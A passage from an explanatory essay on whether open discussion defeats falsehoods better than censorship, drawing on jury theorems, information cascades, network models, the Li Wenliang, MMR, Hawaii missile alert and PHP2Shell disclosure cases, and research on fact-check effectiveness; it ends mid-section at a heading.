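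Copying does as much damage. If all 101 people repeat one commentator who is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is also right only 55 per cent of the time. Partial copying is nearly as bad. The table assumes that some of the 101 repeat this commentator's verdict and the rest judge independently.

| Votes that follow the commentator | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
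| 10 | 75% |
| 20 | 59% |
| 30 | 55% |
| All 101 | 55% |

Thirty votes are enough because they all go to the same answer. The other 71 people hardly ever favour one answer by more than 30 votes, so the commentator almost always decides the result. A population in which most people think for themselves can therefore look diverse and still be no more reliable than a single commentator.

Copying is sometimes the better strategy. If the commentator were an expert who was right 95 per cent of the time, a crowd of imitators would do better than 101 independent amateurs. But the imitators would have to pick the right expert, and they often disagree about who that is.

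Independence is also hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that voters who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes because they rely on the same evidence. If a witness lies convincingly, all twelve jurors are likely to reach the wrong verdict. A theorist can try to remove this dependence by considering only cases in which the shared evidence is the same. But some of those cases will involve misleading evidence, and in those each voter will probably do worse than chance, so it is hard to secure both independence and competence.

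Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann's later version of the theorem allows for misleading evidence. It assumes that voters are competent more often than not. Larger groups are still more likely to be right, but their chance of being right no longer approaches certainty. Its limit is the probability that the evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way. If the evidence is misleading on one question in five and helpful on the rest, even an enormous electorate will be right only about 80 per cent of the time. In the bakery example, a thousand sensible neighbours could all have blamed the baker because three families fell ill after eating the same bread.

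Discussion gives people evidence they lacked, which should make each of them more competent, but it also makes their judgements more alike, which weakens the case for trusting the majority. Condorcet's theorem is about counting votes, so it cannot show which effect will be larger.

### Information cascades

The order in which people make up their minds matters too. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has a private hint about whether it is worthwhile and sees what earlier people did, but not their hints. A cascade begins when someone does best to follow the others regardless of their own hint.

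Suppose a new herbal remedy is useless, and people decide in turn whether to take it.

1. Ann's hint happens to be favourable, so she takes the remedy.
2. Ben's hint is also favourable. He takes it too.
3. Carla's hint is unfavourable. She can see that two people took the remedy, which suggests more favourable hints than unfavourable ones, so she ignores her own hint and takes it.
4. Dev's hint is unfavourable. He knows that Carla would have taken the remedy whatever her hint was, so her choice tells him nothing. He is in the position she was in, and he takes it as well.

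Everyone after Dev reasons the same way. If the next 96 people all receive unfavourable hints, 98 of the 100 hints are against the remedy, yet all 100 people take it. The crowd fails because the later choices carry no new information, not because anyone is foolish, dishonest or trying to fit in.

In the cascade model, people whose hints are right 55 per cent of the time end up in the correct cascade only about 57 per cent of the time, however long the queue. With the same hints, 101 people voting secretly would reach a correct majority 84 per cent of the time. Cascades also start quickly. Even when hints are barely better than guesses, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is less than one in a thousand.

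People in the queue would do much better if they could see one another's hints. Others could then use Dev's unfavourable hint as evidence even if he took the remedy, and a long enough run of such hints would change what people did. This supports the sunlight argument where people exchange reasons, but much less where they mostly see how many others have already agreed.

Cascades are also fragile, which should encourage anyone who answers falsehoods. In the remedy example, the consensus rests on two hints, and people who understand this will change their minds if someone publishes a reasonably good laboratory test. A single public answer can undo a cascade that thousands of people follow, but a little misleading news can break a correct cascade just as easily. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), in which the same three authors and Omer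 Tamuz review thirty years of research, describes the same range of outcomes, from observation of others pooling information efficiently to it stopping learning completely.

### Networks and selected evidence

People in a cascade see too little of one another's evidence, but showing everyone all of it at once can also cause problems, as the philosopher Kevin Zollman found in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his model, scientists choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Each scientist uses whichever treatment currently looks better, shares the results with certain colleagues, and revises their view based on what those colleagues report. A scientist who gives up on the new treatment produces no further evidence about it.

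Suppose the new treatment is better but does badly in the first few trials. If every scientist sees those trials, they may all abandon it, and nobody will discover the mistake. If each scientist hears from only two colleagues, the bad results spread slowly, and some scientists keep testing long enough to find that the treatment is better. In Zollman's simulations, sparsely connected communities reached the truth more often than fully connected ones, but took longer. He later gave research on stomach ulcers as a real example. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and researchers largely dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

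This result does not justify secrecy in general. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, showed that sparse connections help only when the question is hard, for instance because the treatments are nearly equal and the trials are small. On easier questions, sharing everything is quicker and about as reliable. On hard questions, the belief and time premises can conflict, because the community most likely to find the truth may find it too late.

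Everyone in Zollman's model is honest. In *The Misinformation Age* (2019), O'Connor and James Weatherall add a propagandist to the network, along with policymakers who do no research themselves. The policymakers learn from some of the scientists and from the propagandist, who shares only the real studies that happen to support the wrong answer. The scientists can settle on the truth while the policymakers become confident in the wrong answer. O'Connor and Weatherall had in mind the tobacco industry, which funded and publicised research that seemed to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer.

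A made-up example shows why selection works. An old drug helps half of patients, and a new one helps 60 per cent. A hundred teams each test the new drug on ten patients. By chance alone, it will help fewer than five patients in about 17 of these studies, exactly five in 20, and more than five in 63. The propagandist circulates only the 17, in which the new drug seems to help about 36 per cent of patients. A reader who studies those 17 and another 17 picked at random from the full hundred will get an average of about 48 per cent, and will still conclude that the old drug is better. If each team tested 100 patients instead, fewer than two studies in a hundred would make the new drug look worse than the old one, so the propagandist would have few to circulate.

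A fact-checker who examined the 17 studies individually would find nothing false in them. The useful response is to tell readers that someone chose the studies, who paid for the selection, and what was left out. This is closer to Brandeis's disclosure remedy than to a rebuttal.

A competitor could also publish the other 83 studies. In a 1986 model that Goldman and Cox discuss, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that rivalry between interested parties can bring out all the relevant facts even if the decision-maker is naive. The model assumes that the parties may withhold facts but cannot lie, and that whenever the decision-maker is about to choose wrongly, at least one party would gain by revealing more. This is probably the best formal support for open competition. It applies fairly well to two companies in a lawsuit but badly to a rumour about a vaccine, where liars face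 few penalties and the people who would benefit from the truth may have no organisation to speak for them.

O'Connor and Weatherall have also simulated communities whose members distrust evidence from anyone whose opinions differ greatly from their own. They found that such a community can split permanently into two camps. The evidence that would correct the mistaken camp is publicly available, but members of that camp discount it because of its source.

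### Argument as an asymmetric weapon

Truth may still have an advantage. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, argued in a 2017 essay, *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, that it does. He divided methods of winning a dispute into symmetric weapons, which work equally well for either side, and asymmetric weapons, which work better for the side that is right. Violence is symmetric because being right doesn't help anyone win a fight. Rhetoric is also symmetric, since either side can hire good speakers and film-makers. Logical argument is asymmetric because the side that is right has the facts to support it.

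Alexander thought argument changed minds slowly, one person at a time, and mostly among people who were almost ready to change. He did not claim that it usually succeeds. But he argued that over many disputes, a method that favours the truth even slightly will produce progress if people keep using it. If both sides rely on symmetric weapons instead, the richer or louder side wins, and it is right only by coincidence. In Condorcet's terms, argument needs only to raise each person's chance of being right to a little above one half.

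He also doubted the evidence that facts do not persuade, because he thought hardly anyone had tried to persuade people with them. Most of what people call debate is one side broadcasting its views to the other. He had in mind conversations between two people who respect each other, both want to find out who is right, and have no audience to impress. A public argument between strangers meets almost none of these conditions.

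The drug example illustrates both his point and its weakness. Supporters of the new drug can cite 63 favourable studies and opponents can cite 17 against it, so the side that is right has far more evidence in a long and thorough exchange. But if the audience will read only ten studies from each side, both sides can supply ten and the advantage disappears. Argument favours the truth only if people pay attention long enough to notice that one side has run out of evidence.

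The asymmetry can even favour falsehood when a claim takes less effort to make than to refute. The bakery rumour took a minute to write, and the baker needed an inspection to answer it. Ingber also worried that a speaker who frankly admits the limits of the evidence may lose to a demagogue who offers certainty. Alexander himself asked in a 2019 follow-up, *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, whether reasoning might sometimes favour the wrong side, as when a traditional practice works for reasons that nobody can state and a clever critic persuades people to drop it. His original argument is most convincing for questions that people have time to discuss and whose answers they can check. It also gives a reason to protect argument in particular, which is a narrower category than speech.

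### When truth has an advantage

Together, the models suggest that open discussion favours the truth when people judge with some independence, do at least slightly better than chance on the question, and can see the same evidence, including what some speakers would rather leave out.

People who see the same evidence tend to reach the same conclusions, but the cascade model suggests that they can keep much of their independence if they share their evidence and withhold their verdicts, at least until everyone has formed a view. Scientific referees do something like this when they write separate reports on the same paper, and so does a committee whose members write down their estimates before anyone speaks. A public count of how many people already agree spreads the verdict without the evidence.

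Competence varies with the question as well as the person. The same people may judge reliably whether a local road is dangerous but do worse than chance on a rare side effect of a drug, where the most vivid evidence is a frightening story. Adding participants makes the group's judgment of the road more accurate, but it can make their judgment of the drug less accurate unless someone first supplies figures on how often the side effect occurs.

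In Condorcet's terms, a censor who decides what everyone may hear resembles the commentator whom all 101 people copy. Censorship could be an improvement if the crowd already follows a commentator who is right less often than the censor. But people can stop copying a bad commentator, and a bad censor is harder to detect, for the reason Mill gave.

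## Which civilisation-scale harms open discussion can prevent

Whether a slow or unreliable remedy is good enough depends on the harm. There are at least five kinds of civilisation-scale information harm, and people who try to prevent them by speaking face a different obstacle with each.

| Kind of harm | Hard case | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Officials suppress a true warning | A doctor's message in Wuhan, 2019 | The speaker gets into trouble |
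| A false belief spreads slowly | The MMR vaccine and autism, from 1998 | A stubborn minority is enough to cause outbreaks |
| A false alarm leaves no time to reply | Hawaii's missile alert, 2018 | The correction comes too late |
| People stop trusting any source | The night the Wuhan doctor died, 2020 | Listeners discount the answer |
| The information is true but dangerous | Two flaws in web software, 2026 | There is nothing to refute |

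Real events mix these kinds. A true warning can be partly wrong, and a false alarm can make people ignore the next real one.

### True warnings that officials suppress

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told a private chat group of former classmates that doctors had confirmed seven cases of SARS at a seafood market. SARS is a deadly lung disease that had spread from China in 2002 and 2003. He attached a laboratory result and an 11-second scan. An hour later he added that the cause was a coronavirus whose exact type was still unknown, and asked the group to warn their families but not to share the news further. Someone shared screenshots anyway, and they spread quickly.

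The next day the city's health commission announced 27 cases of viral pneumonia and said it had found no clear sign of transmission between people. On 3 January police reprimanded Li in writing. He developed a fever a week later and died of COVID-19 on 7 February.

Public anger led to a national inquiry, whose findings the state news agency Xinhua (2020) published. The investigators called Li's reprimand improper and found that police had not followed procedure. One of the two officers named on the reprimand had not taken part in the interview. But the investigators also found that Li had forwarded unverified information that was partly inaccurate, since the virus was a new one and not SARS. The police had relied in part on the health commission's bulletin.

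Li's mistake makes this a better test of the sunlight argument than an accurate warning would be. An honest moderator who compared his message with the official bulletin that week might well have deleted it as misinformation, even though it was more useful than the bulletin. The health commission could instead have corrected the error and kept the warning by replying that the virus resembled SARS but was new. The censor premise holds here because the censor's standard of truth was the bulletin that Li's warning called into question.

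Nobody can say how many lives an open discussion in Wuhan would have saved. Two internal notices about the outbreak had already leaked on the day Li wrote, so some of the news was out. But the warning seems to have helped where people acted on it. Luo Yijun, then deputy head of Taiwan's disease control agency, came across Li's message online on 31 December, judged it credible and started precautions. China's own Supreme People's Court wrote in February that it might have been fortunate if the public had believed the "rumours" and begun wearing masks.

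The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no independent democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a substantial famine. He thought famines were easy to prevent if a government seriously tried, and that one facing elections, opposition parties and independent newspapers "cannot help but make such an effort". On this account, newspapers inform the government that people are starving and put political pressure on ministers to act. ThePrint sets out his main Indian comparison: India has had no substantial famine since the Bengal famine of 1943, four years before British rule ended, although its democracy has had many other failings.

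Critics have looked for counterexamples to Sen's claim. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, tested it against the 1966–67 famine in the Indian state of Bihar, when India had been an independent democracy for almost twenty years. He also pointed out that Sen's argument rests partly on assumptions about what motivates people, as well as on the historical record. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) uses Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe as its test case. Officials there harassed journalists and censored heavily, but according to the post, newspapers would still have reported a famine and voters could still have removed Mugabe, so a famine there would have counted against Sen.

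Both disputes are about how to define Sen's qualifiers. A defender can reply that Bihar's famine was not "substantial" or that Zimbabwe's press was not "relatively free", but if they define those words only after seeing the deaths, the claim becomes as hard to test as Milton's "free and open encounter". One can still defend the weaker claim that a free press makes mass starvation much less likely, because mass starvation is conspicuous and somebody is plainly responsible for it. By the same reasoning, we should expect the press to fail where starvation is less visible. Dan Banik, who studies hunger in India, observed that the country's bureaucracy responds well to a visible threat of famine, but starvation in isolated areas continues because few people see it, even when the country has plenty of food.

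Sen's mechanism is also closer to disclosure than to counterspeech. Reporters who describe empty villages reveal a fact that officials would like to ignore, and no one has to correct a false belief among the villagers.

### Slow rumours about vaccines

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, on twelve children. Wakefield suggested that the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might be linked to autism. Other researchers answered him repeatedly, and in 2002 a Danish study of more than half a million children found no link. Even so, the share of two-year-olds in England who had received the vaccine fell from about 92 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 80 per cent in 2003–04. It was back above 90 per cent by 2012.

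Most parents came to accept the evidence, so supporters of the sunlight argument can fairly count this as a success. But children who had missed the vaccine in the meantime often stayed unprotected. A measles outbreak around Swansea, in Wales, led to more than a thousand reported cases in 2012 and 2013, many in older children whose parents had turned down the vaccine years before.

Vaccination is also an unusually hard case for open debate, which can persuade most doubters and still not prevent outbreaks. Measles is so contagious that about 95 per cent of people need to be immune to stop it spreading. Suppose a rumour puts off 10 per cent of parents, everyone else vaccinates, and rebuttals win back six in ten of the doubters. Then 96 per cent of children get the vaccine and outbreaks die out. If the rumour puts off 20 per cent and rebuttals again win back six in ten, only 92 per cent of children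 get the vaccine and measles can spread.

Brandeis's exception for emergencies does not cover a harm as slow as the fall in vaccination rates after Wakefield linked the MMR vaccine to autism. A censor may not have done better than open discussion when it mattered most. In 1998, a moderator who deferred to leading medical journals would have left Wakefield's claim up, because one of those journals had published it. The case for removing the claim grew stronger as studies contradicting it accumulated, but by then much of the damage to vaccination rates had already happened.

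Disclosure achieved some of what rebuttal had not. In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer reported that lawyers preparing a case against vaccine manufacturers had funded Wakefield's research. After further revelations and a long hearing before Britain's medical regulator, *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. Laws or platform rules that stopped people from challenging published medical findings would have hindered Deer too.

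### Hawaii's 38 minutes

At 8.07 on the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed an official alert that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. A worker at the state's emergency management agency had mistaken an exercise for a real attack. The agency posted a correction on Twitter about 13 minutes later, but did not send one to phones until about 38 minutes after the alert. It had never prepared a message for cancelling a false alarm.

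A missile from North Korea would have taken only about 20 minutes to arrive, and some people spent the whole time believing they were about to die. The incident went no further because the armed forces knew no attack was under way. But if someone with authority over nuclear weapons believed a similar false alarm, millions of people could be killed before anyone could discuss it.

Officials knew the truth within minutes, so a correct answer was available, but it did not reach enough people in time. The alarm had gone to almost everyone's phone at once, with a loud tone, while the first correction reached only people who happened to be looking at Twitter.

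This is the kind of emergency Brandeis had in mind, but a censor would not have helped, because the false statement came from the state through a channel that any sensible moderator would treat as authoritative. A rule against contradicting official emergency alerts would have made things worse, because Tulsi Gabbard, who represented Hawaii in Congress, posted that the alarm was false well before the official correction reached people's phones. Better procedures could have prevented the harm, such as requiring a second person to approve an alert and keeping a cancellation ready to send on the same channel. Even if discussion is too slow for an emergency, suppression may also be too slow, or may target the wrong message.

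### When people trust no source

At about 9.30 p.m. on 6 February 2020, a Chinese newspaper reported that Li Wenliang had died. Three hours later his hospital said its doctors were still trying to save him, and before dawn it announced that he had died at 2.58 a.m. According to Xinhua, investigators attributed the conflicting reports to a long effort to revive him, in which doctors began using a machine for chest compressions at 9.30, later connected him to an artificial lung, and kept going because he was young and a colleague.

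That may be what happened, but the explanation came from a state whose police had reprimanded Li for a warning that turned out to be important. China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020) criticises the inquiry for conceding that the police had acted improperly but otherwise avoiding the central question about them. In an accompanying interview, the investigators blamed "hostile forces" for portraying Li as an opponent of the system. Readers who already suspected a cover-up had little reason to change their minds.

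A rebuttal can lose most of its effect when its source loses credibility. Suppose a listener thinks a rumour about a hospital is as likely to be true as false, and the hospital denies it. If she believes the hospital denies 95 per cent of false rumours but only 10 per cent of true ones, the denial should lower her estimate that the rumour is true from 50 per cent to about 10. If she believes it denies the same share of false rumours but 80 per cent of true ones, the denial should lower her estimate only to about 46. Both estimates are reasonable given her beliefs about the hospital, so the belief premise can fail without anyone being irrational.

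Censorship can cause this sort of distrust. People who have watched officials delete true posts will reasonably treat an official denial as weak evidence. Lifting the censorship doesn't automatically restore trust, and distrust also grows in countries that hardly censor at all. One example is the lasting belief that fraud decided the 2020 American election. Fakes can add to the problem. When they are common, liars can dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

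More answers from a distrusted source will not help much, because listeners will discount them all. Evidence that people can check for themselves could help, as could an answer from somebody they already believe. An institution can also admit mistakes it could have hidden, which gives listeners some evidence that it does not deny everything. Open discussion allows these steps but does not make them likely, and they take far longer than correcting a single claim.

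### Information hazards

The sunlight argument assumes that the dangerous statement is false, but true information can also be dangerous, and rebuttal can't counter it. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) used the term "information hazard" for the risk that a true piece of information will do harm, or help someone to do harm, if it spreads.

The forum post *Types of information hazards* summarises how Bostrom classified these hazards. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to facts that are already known. A public argument about whether a method is too dangerous to publish can therefore be hazardous itself, because people can learn from it where to look.

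Meiklejohn and Scanlon both allowed for such cases, but the same facts often help people trying to prevent the harm.

In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) described a clash between two clichés about secrecy. Computer experts say there is "no security through obscurity", while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships". Both can be right, because they make different assumptions about who learns more from publication. Open-source programmers, who publish their code for anyone to inspect, expect attackers to find weaknesses anyway and hope that friendly readers will find and fix them sooner. An army expects the enemy to learn a great deal from a map of its minefield, and doesn't need outsiders' help to improve the minefield.

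Swire's model ranks these effects as high or low instead of measuring them. According to *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004), one of its variables is how much an attacker learns from each attack. A hidden minefield may surprise the first soldiers who enter it, and they may not come back to report it. Someone attacking a website can try thousands of times from another continent and learn from every failure, so hiding a weakness there gives less protection.

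*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) addresses the same question for research on artificial intelligence. The factors it covers include whether an adequate defence exists and whether people outside the scientific community would discover the knowledge independently.

A made-up example shows how those two factors interact. A flaw affects 1,000 servers, and a repair is ready. If the developers publish both, 700 owners install the repair in time, leaving the other 300 servers exposed. If the developers keep quiet and repair nothing, no servers are exposed unless an attacker finds the flaw independently, which exposes all 1,000. Publication therefore exposes fewer servers on average when the chance of independent discovery is above 30 per cent. If no repair exists, publication exposes all 1,000, so secrecy can't expose more.

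Developers often choose a compromise called coordinated disclosure. They first tell a few trusted organisations, which agree to keep the information secret for a time (an embargo), and publish later. If companies running 600 of the 1,000 servers install the repair before publication, and 30 per cent of the remaining 400 are slow to update afterwards, attackers can reach only 120. The drawback is that a leak during the embargo would catch many owners unprepared.

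Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publishing software flaws often favours defenders, but warn AI researchers not to assume the same of their own work. A software company can fix a flaw and send the update to every customer, but if researchers publish a cheap way to produce persuasive fraud, nobody can send the victims a fix.

### The PHP flaws

A leak in October 2026 tested coordinated disclosure on a very large scale. Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites, could let an outsider take control of a server. The pair was nicknamed PHP2Shell.

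According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, but nobody then knew a practical way to exploit it. Every possible repair had drawbacks, the security team worked by consensus, and the repair stalled repeatedly. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. Another firm, Wiz, reported it within two weeks. AI tools had helped researchers find a way to exploit the flaw, and attackers were clearly becoming more likely to find one too.

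The developers prepared fixes and shared them with large web hosts under an embargo. On 20 October, a day or two before the planned release, a user posted the flaws' official identification numbers on the forum Hacker News, apparently without knowing about the embargo (Tom's Hardware, *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*). The post contained no technical details and overstated the flaws' severity. That evening Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies spread before the firm could delete it, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026). The PHP project released the fixes the next day.

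Attackers learned from the leak that a serious flaw existed, which is an attention hazard, but website owners learned of it too. European and British security authorities then told organisations to prepare to update, and the European authority suggested they consider taking exposed systems offline until a fix arrived (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). Owners could act on that advice without knowing how the attack worked.

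Whittaker (*PHP had a rough week for security*, 2026) concluded that coordinated disclosure had worked, because the embargo largely held and no initial wave of mass hacking followed. He also thought the world had been lucky, since many servers remained unpatched and the flaws were hard to exploit. Reports of earlier attacks are disputed. Arghire (*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026) dated the first attempts to 17 October, before the leak. Barnes (*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, 2026) argued that reports of early exploitation did not hold up and that the software company Chainguard was wrong to cite them as a reason for releasing fixes ahead of everyone else. By December, Irei (*PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026) had asked whether the whole response was an overreaction. The absence of an initial wave of mass hacking could mean that the precautions worked or that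 the danger was smaller than people feared.

Ten weeks of secrecy with a set release date probably protected many websites. The two years of secrecy before that are harder to defend. The PHP Foundation itself called the delay a "structural failure" and blamed both the team's decision-making and its lack of resources. Publishing the suspicion in 2024 might have helped attackers, but keeping it private prevented companies that depended on PHP from pressing for a decision or offering to pay for one.

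### Who decides what is hazardous

Critics of the idea of an information hazard worry that officials will use the label to hide whatever embarrasses them. Bostrom's definition is broad enough that a government could apply it to Li's message or a report of famine with little distortion, because news of an epidemic can cause panic and news of a food shortage can cause hoarding.

The label "dangerous" is in some ways more open to abuse than "misinformation" is. A person accused of spreading a falsehood can try to prove that the claim is true, but truth is no defence against the charge that it is dangerous. An official who applies the label may also refuse to explain the decision, because a full explanation would reveal the secret. Secrecy can have other motives too, as when a company says it is hiding a flaw to protect its customers but is trying to protect its sales. *A Theory of Disclosure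 for Security and Competitive Reasons* separates the effect of disclosure on security from its effect on competition.

Some people worry that officials will use the term "information hazard" to justify censorship. Bostrom's definition only describes a risk and doesn't imply that anyone should be silenced. It applies equally to a scientist deciding what to leave out of her own paper. But officials could still use the term to justify censorship, whatever the definition implies.

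A more useful reply is to distinguish warnings from methods. Li's message told people about a danger they could reduce by wearing masks or avoiding the market, whereas working instructions for an attack mainly help would-be attackers. The security authorities announced that the PHP flaws existed while the developers withheld the details. A secrecy rule that covered only methods would give officials no excuse for hiding an outbreak. It could also require an end date for the secrecy and let independent experts see the material and challenge the decision to withhold it.

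The distinction is imperfect, because even a bare announcement can help an attacker, through what Bostrom calls idea and attention hazards, and independent experts may share the official's interests. But it puts the burden of justification on officials who want to withhold information, where the historical cases suggest it belongs. Outsiders can eventually check an official's reason for withholding a technical method for a few weeks while engineers repair something. But an official who wants to withhold the news that people are ill because the public might panic is asking for the power that the Wuhan police used against Li.

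## Whether people who see a correction believe it

Experiments on corrections usually show participants the rebuttal directly, so they test whether people believe a correction but not whether they would come across it. In most of these experiments, people who see a correction end up with more accurate beliefs. The correction rarely removes the false belief completely, and much of the improvement can disappear within weeks.

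### The dispute over the average effect

*A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023) combined 205 results into one estimate and concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science had failed on average. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Butler, DeGutis and colleagues objected that this null result came from averaging two different things.

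Suppose people rate their belief in a false claim from 0 to 10. Those who never saw the claim average 2, those who saw only the claim average 8, and those who saw it and then read a correction average 5. The correction lowered belief by 3 points, but belief is still 3 points higher than among people who never saw the claim. The 2023 analysis counted the reduction as positive and the remaining increase as negative, so this correction would score zero even though it undid half of the claim's effect.

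Chan and Albarracín (2025), in their *Reply to* Butler and colleagues, defended the method. Only 28 per cent of the experiments reported both measurements, and researchers who study corrections seemed to be leaving their failures unpublished. But Chan and Albarracín agreed that corrections work to some extent. Measured on its own, the effect of a correction was 0.39 standard deviations, so about 65 per cent of people who saw no correction believed the claim more than the average person who saw one. If failures went unpublished, the true effect is smaller. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, distrusts such averages altogether, because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies.

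The two sides disagreed less than the exchange suggests. In the same month, Albarracín and one of Butler's co-authors both signed *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association. It concluded that debunking generally reduces false beliefs without eliminating them. The same seems true of conspiracy theories. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, describes a meta-analysis in which fact-checks and alternative explanations modestly reduced belief, and conversations with AI systems can lower false beliefs too.

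The belief premise also requires people to judge an answer on its merits, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Van der Linden and colleagues report that corrections work best when they explain in detail why a claim is wrong, and that a rude correction works as well as a polite one. Both findings suggest that people respond to the content. But *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* reports an experiment in which participants were more likely to believe a correction from someone who seemed expert and honest.

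### The backfire effect

For several years, many researchers thought that corrections could make false beliefs stronger. The idea came largely from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). It describes a 2005 experiment in which 130 American students read a mock news article. In the article, President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students, chosen at random, also read that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction.

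Among conservatives, 32 per cent of those who saw no correction agreed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the invasion, compared with 64 per cent of those who saw the correction. Among everyone else, agreement was 22 per cent without the correction and 13 per cent with it. Nyhan and Reifler called the conservatives' reaction a "backfire effect". They suggested that people who argue hard against an unwelcome fact can end up with more reasons in mind for their old belief than they had before.

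A second round in 2006, with 197 students, gave mixed results. A correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue backfired among conservatives, and the share of them who agreed with the claim rose from 36 to 67 per cent. But in a simpler version of the Iraq test, the correction persuaded conservatives this time. A correction of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research worked on centrists and conservatives but had no clear effect on liberals.

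The first Iraq result came from only 33 conservatives, so a few people could have produced the whole jump. The wording may also have contributed. Students rated the statement that Saddam had hidden or destroyed the weapons right before American forces arrived. A reader who has just learned that nobody found any weapons might explain their absence that way.

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale. They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people, covering 52 issues on the kind of polarised topics where backfire seemed most likely. None of the corrections backfired, and people across the political spectrum moved at least part of the way towards the facts. Partisanship still mattered, and Wood told Poynter (2016) that people were especially glad to accept a correction that embarrassed the other side.

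Van der Linden and colleagues now describe backfire as fairly rare, and Nyhan has come to a similar view. In *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions*, he attributes the persistence of false beliefs more to politicians and media that keep repeating false claims and tying them to group identities. This would help explain why so many Republicans still believed in 2022 that fraud had decided the 2020 election. Corrections could have persuaded them for a while, until they heard the claim again.

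### Results from several countries

Most of this research was American until Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, as if 59 in every 100 people had moved down one point and the rest had not moved. Fact-checking organisations helped to run the study and had an interest in the result, but according to Full Fact's *Fact checking works* (2021), the partners had decided to write up the findings whatever they were.

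Corrections about COVID-19 vaccines had a smaller effect. Porter, Velez and Wood (2023), in *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, tested them on 10,600 people and found that accuracy rose by 0.16 points on a four-point scale. Accuracy rose least among the third of participants who were most sceptical of vaccines.

In both studies the falsehoods had even smaller effects, changing beliefs by less than 0.07 points in the first and 0.09 in the second. Many participants had probably heard the claims before, so these small effects don't show that the falsehoods were harmless. In the ten-country study, 36 per cent of people who saw neither the falsehood nor the correction already agreed that mRNA vaccines permanently alter DNA.

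Averages also don't show who changed their mind. *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers' false beliefs?* measured young Chinese people's opinions of a false story before and after a fact-check. The share who disbelieved it rose from 43.1 to 65.4 per cent. The share who believed it fell by only about 7 points, while the share who were unsure fell by about 15. The comparison group was much more credulous at the start, so the study is weak evidence of how well fact-checks work. But the pattern fits Mill's expectation that argument mainly benefits bystanders.

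### How long corrections last

Most of the effects in Porter and Wood's four-country study were still visible after two weeks. Other studies have found faster decay. In the ten-country study, about 39 per cent of the gain remained after two weeks, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no lasting gain. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites research in the United States, Britain and Canada that found the effects of COVID-19 fact-checks disappeared within weeks.

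*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026), by Hyunjin Song, Je Hoon Chae and Tim Groeling, reports two experiments with 6,983 people in which fact-checks changed beliefs immediately but the effects largely faded within two weeks. Simple reminders made the effects last significantly longer. By contrast, van der Linden and colleagues cite a study in which debunking was still partly effective after as long as two years. They think people return to their old beliefs mainly because they forget the correction, or forget that its source was credible.

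Fading matters more when people act on a correction long after reading it. The baker needed customers to believe the inspection report only until Saturday, so a two-week effect was enough. A parent who reads a rebuttal about the MMR vaccine before their child is born will not decide whether to vaccinate for more than a year. Someone has to keep repeating the correction in such cases, but fact-checkers tend to publish a rebuttal once and move on to the next rumour.

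### Continued influence

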